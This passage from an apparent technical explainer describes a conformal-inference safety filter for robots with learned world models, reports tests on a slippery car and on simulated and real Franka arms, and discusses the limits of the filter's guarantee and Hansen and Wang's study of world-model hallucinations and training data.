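The filter evaluates an action by the worst state within a set radius of the model's prediction, and it bases that radius on the model's recent errors. An accurate model gets a small radius, so the robot can work normally. The radius is at its maximum at the start of a run, when the filter has few errors to base it on.

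The radius comes from adaptive conformal inference, a method that Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021 and that ACoFi also uses. Ordinary conformal calibration fixes a threshold before the robot starts. The adaptive version changes it after every step:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\lambda\,(\alpha-\text{err}_t).$$

Here α is the target miss rate, λ sets the speed of adaptation, and err_t is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. The next radius is the 1 − α_{t+1} quantile of the past errors, with a small correction for sample size.

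Cao and Bansal used α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05. Starting from α_t = 0.20, one miss lowers α_t to 0.16, so the radius must cover 84% of past errors instead of 80%. Each step without a miss raises α_t by 0.01, so four such steps undo one miss. Five misses in a row lower α_t to zero, and the radius goes to its maximum. At 15 steps a second, five steps take a third of a second. The new errors also join the record of past errors, which can widen the radius sooner.

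The prediction error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the slippery area. The filter widened its radius, found unsafe states within it and steered the car away in time.

### Results with robot arms

The next test used a simulated Franka arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. Cao and Bansal trained the world model on 3,000 scripted attempts, 1,286 of which had failed. Under the original conditions, their filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the others'.

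They then disturbed the model by changing the length of its time step or delaying its observations. Their filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than LatentSafe and ACoFi. UNISafe failed even less often, but disagreement was so high that it frequently classed ordinary states as unfamiliar and left the arm stalled. The slippery floor had caused the opposite problem, because disagreement was too low to reveal it.

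Cao and Bansal tested four filters on a real Franka arm that had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed 20 failed and 20 successful throws with each filter in each of three conditions, 480 runs in total. Under normal conditions, every filter rescued many of the throws that would have failed. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, LatentSafe and ACoFi rescued few, while UNISafe and the new filter still rescued many.

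The third condition delayed the camera images by ten steps, or two thirds of a second. The best of the older filters rescued half as many throws as the new one. Each condition had only 20 failed throws, so the difference is at most ten rescues and the exact ratio is uncertain. The new filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, roughly twice as long as the others but fast enough for the arm's 15 commands a second.

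### What the comparison can't catch

The filter can detect an error only after the robot has experienced it. The car in the slippery area still had time to turn, but the robot from the earlier examples might not have time to stop. It travels 0.2 m per step and can slow down by 0.01 m per step, so it needs 1.9 m to stop. If a slope suddenly raises its speed to 0.3 m per step, it needs 4.35 m. If that slope begins 3 m from a wall, the robot can't stop in time even if the filter detects the error immediately.

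The filter also misses a hazard if the encoder leaves it out of both latent states that the filter compares. The two states can match perfectly while the robot drives towards the hazard.

Cao and Bansal prove a guarantee about prediction error, not about collisions. With the settings for the real arm, it says that at least 75% of runs will have misses in no more than

$$0.20+0.25+\frac{17}{T}$$

of their T steps. The 0.25 allows for the cap on the radius, and the last term for the time the method needs to adapt. In a ten-second run of 150 steps, the limit is about 56%. Even if the filter meets the guarantee, the true state can lie outside the radius at the one step that matters. The proof also assumes that the run is exchangeable with the calibration recordings, which may not be true once the backup policy starts moving the robot in ways the recordings don't show.

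### Can better data prevent the errors?

In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) argue that such errors mainly come from gaps in the training data. They trained a model based on Dreamer 4 on recordings of 200 simulated tasks and found three kinds of hallucination (predictions that look plausible but are wrong). The model may reconstruct a scene incorrectly, such as by replacing an unfamiliar maze with one from its training data. It may predict nearly the same future whatever action the robot takes. It may also predict an impossible event, such as a ball jumping back into play after a point in Pong.

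Safety costs were not measured, but each of these errors could corrupt a cost estimate. The second is especially dangerous for a planner. If the model predicts the same future whether a car brakes or accelerates, it will also predict the same cost, and the planner will choose whichever action has the higher predicted reward.

Hansen and Wang also developed three warning signals that need no labels. The first converts a predicted latent state into an image and back, and measures how much it changes. The second measures how unstable a prediction is while the model generates it, and the third measures how much repeated predictions differ. Each signal had a correlation of about 0.80 in absolute value with prediction quality over 24 frames. This is encouraging, although some of the correlation may come from differences between the 200 tasks. The signals also come from the model alone, so they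 may miss a change like the slippery floor until new observations reveal it.

*MEND*, another 2026 method, goes further and tries to repair suspicious parts of a prediction by moving them towards latent states it treats as valid. This could remove an impossible object, but a plausible prediction can still be wrong, as it was for the slippery car.

Whether more data helped Hansen and Wang's model depended on the kind of data. They tested the model on ten new tasks with a planner scored from 0 to 1. Without new data, the planner scored 0.28. Adding 50 recordings of random actions per task made the predicted images much more accurate, but the score fell to 0.23. The score was 0.33 with 50 recordings chosen to explore where the warning signal was high, and 0.36 with recordings of experts or people. These scores come from only three episodes per task, so small differences may be due to chance.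 Still, they are a reason not to judge a model's safety by its average prediction error.

Collecting the most informative data could be dangerous. Hansen and Wang had the agent carry out the plans for which the model's predictions seemed least reliable. That is harmless in a simulator, but on a real robot it would mean deliberately acting where the model is least able to predict an accident. ActSafe also explores where its model is uncertain, but only with policies that meet the cost limit in all its plausible models. An unsafe policy can still pass this check if those models share the same error.
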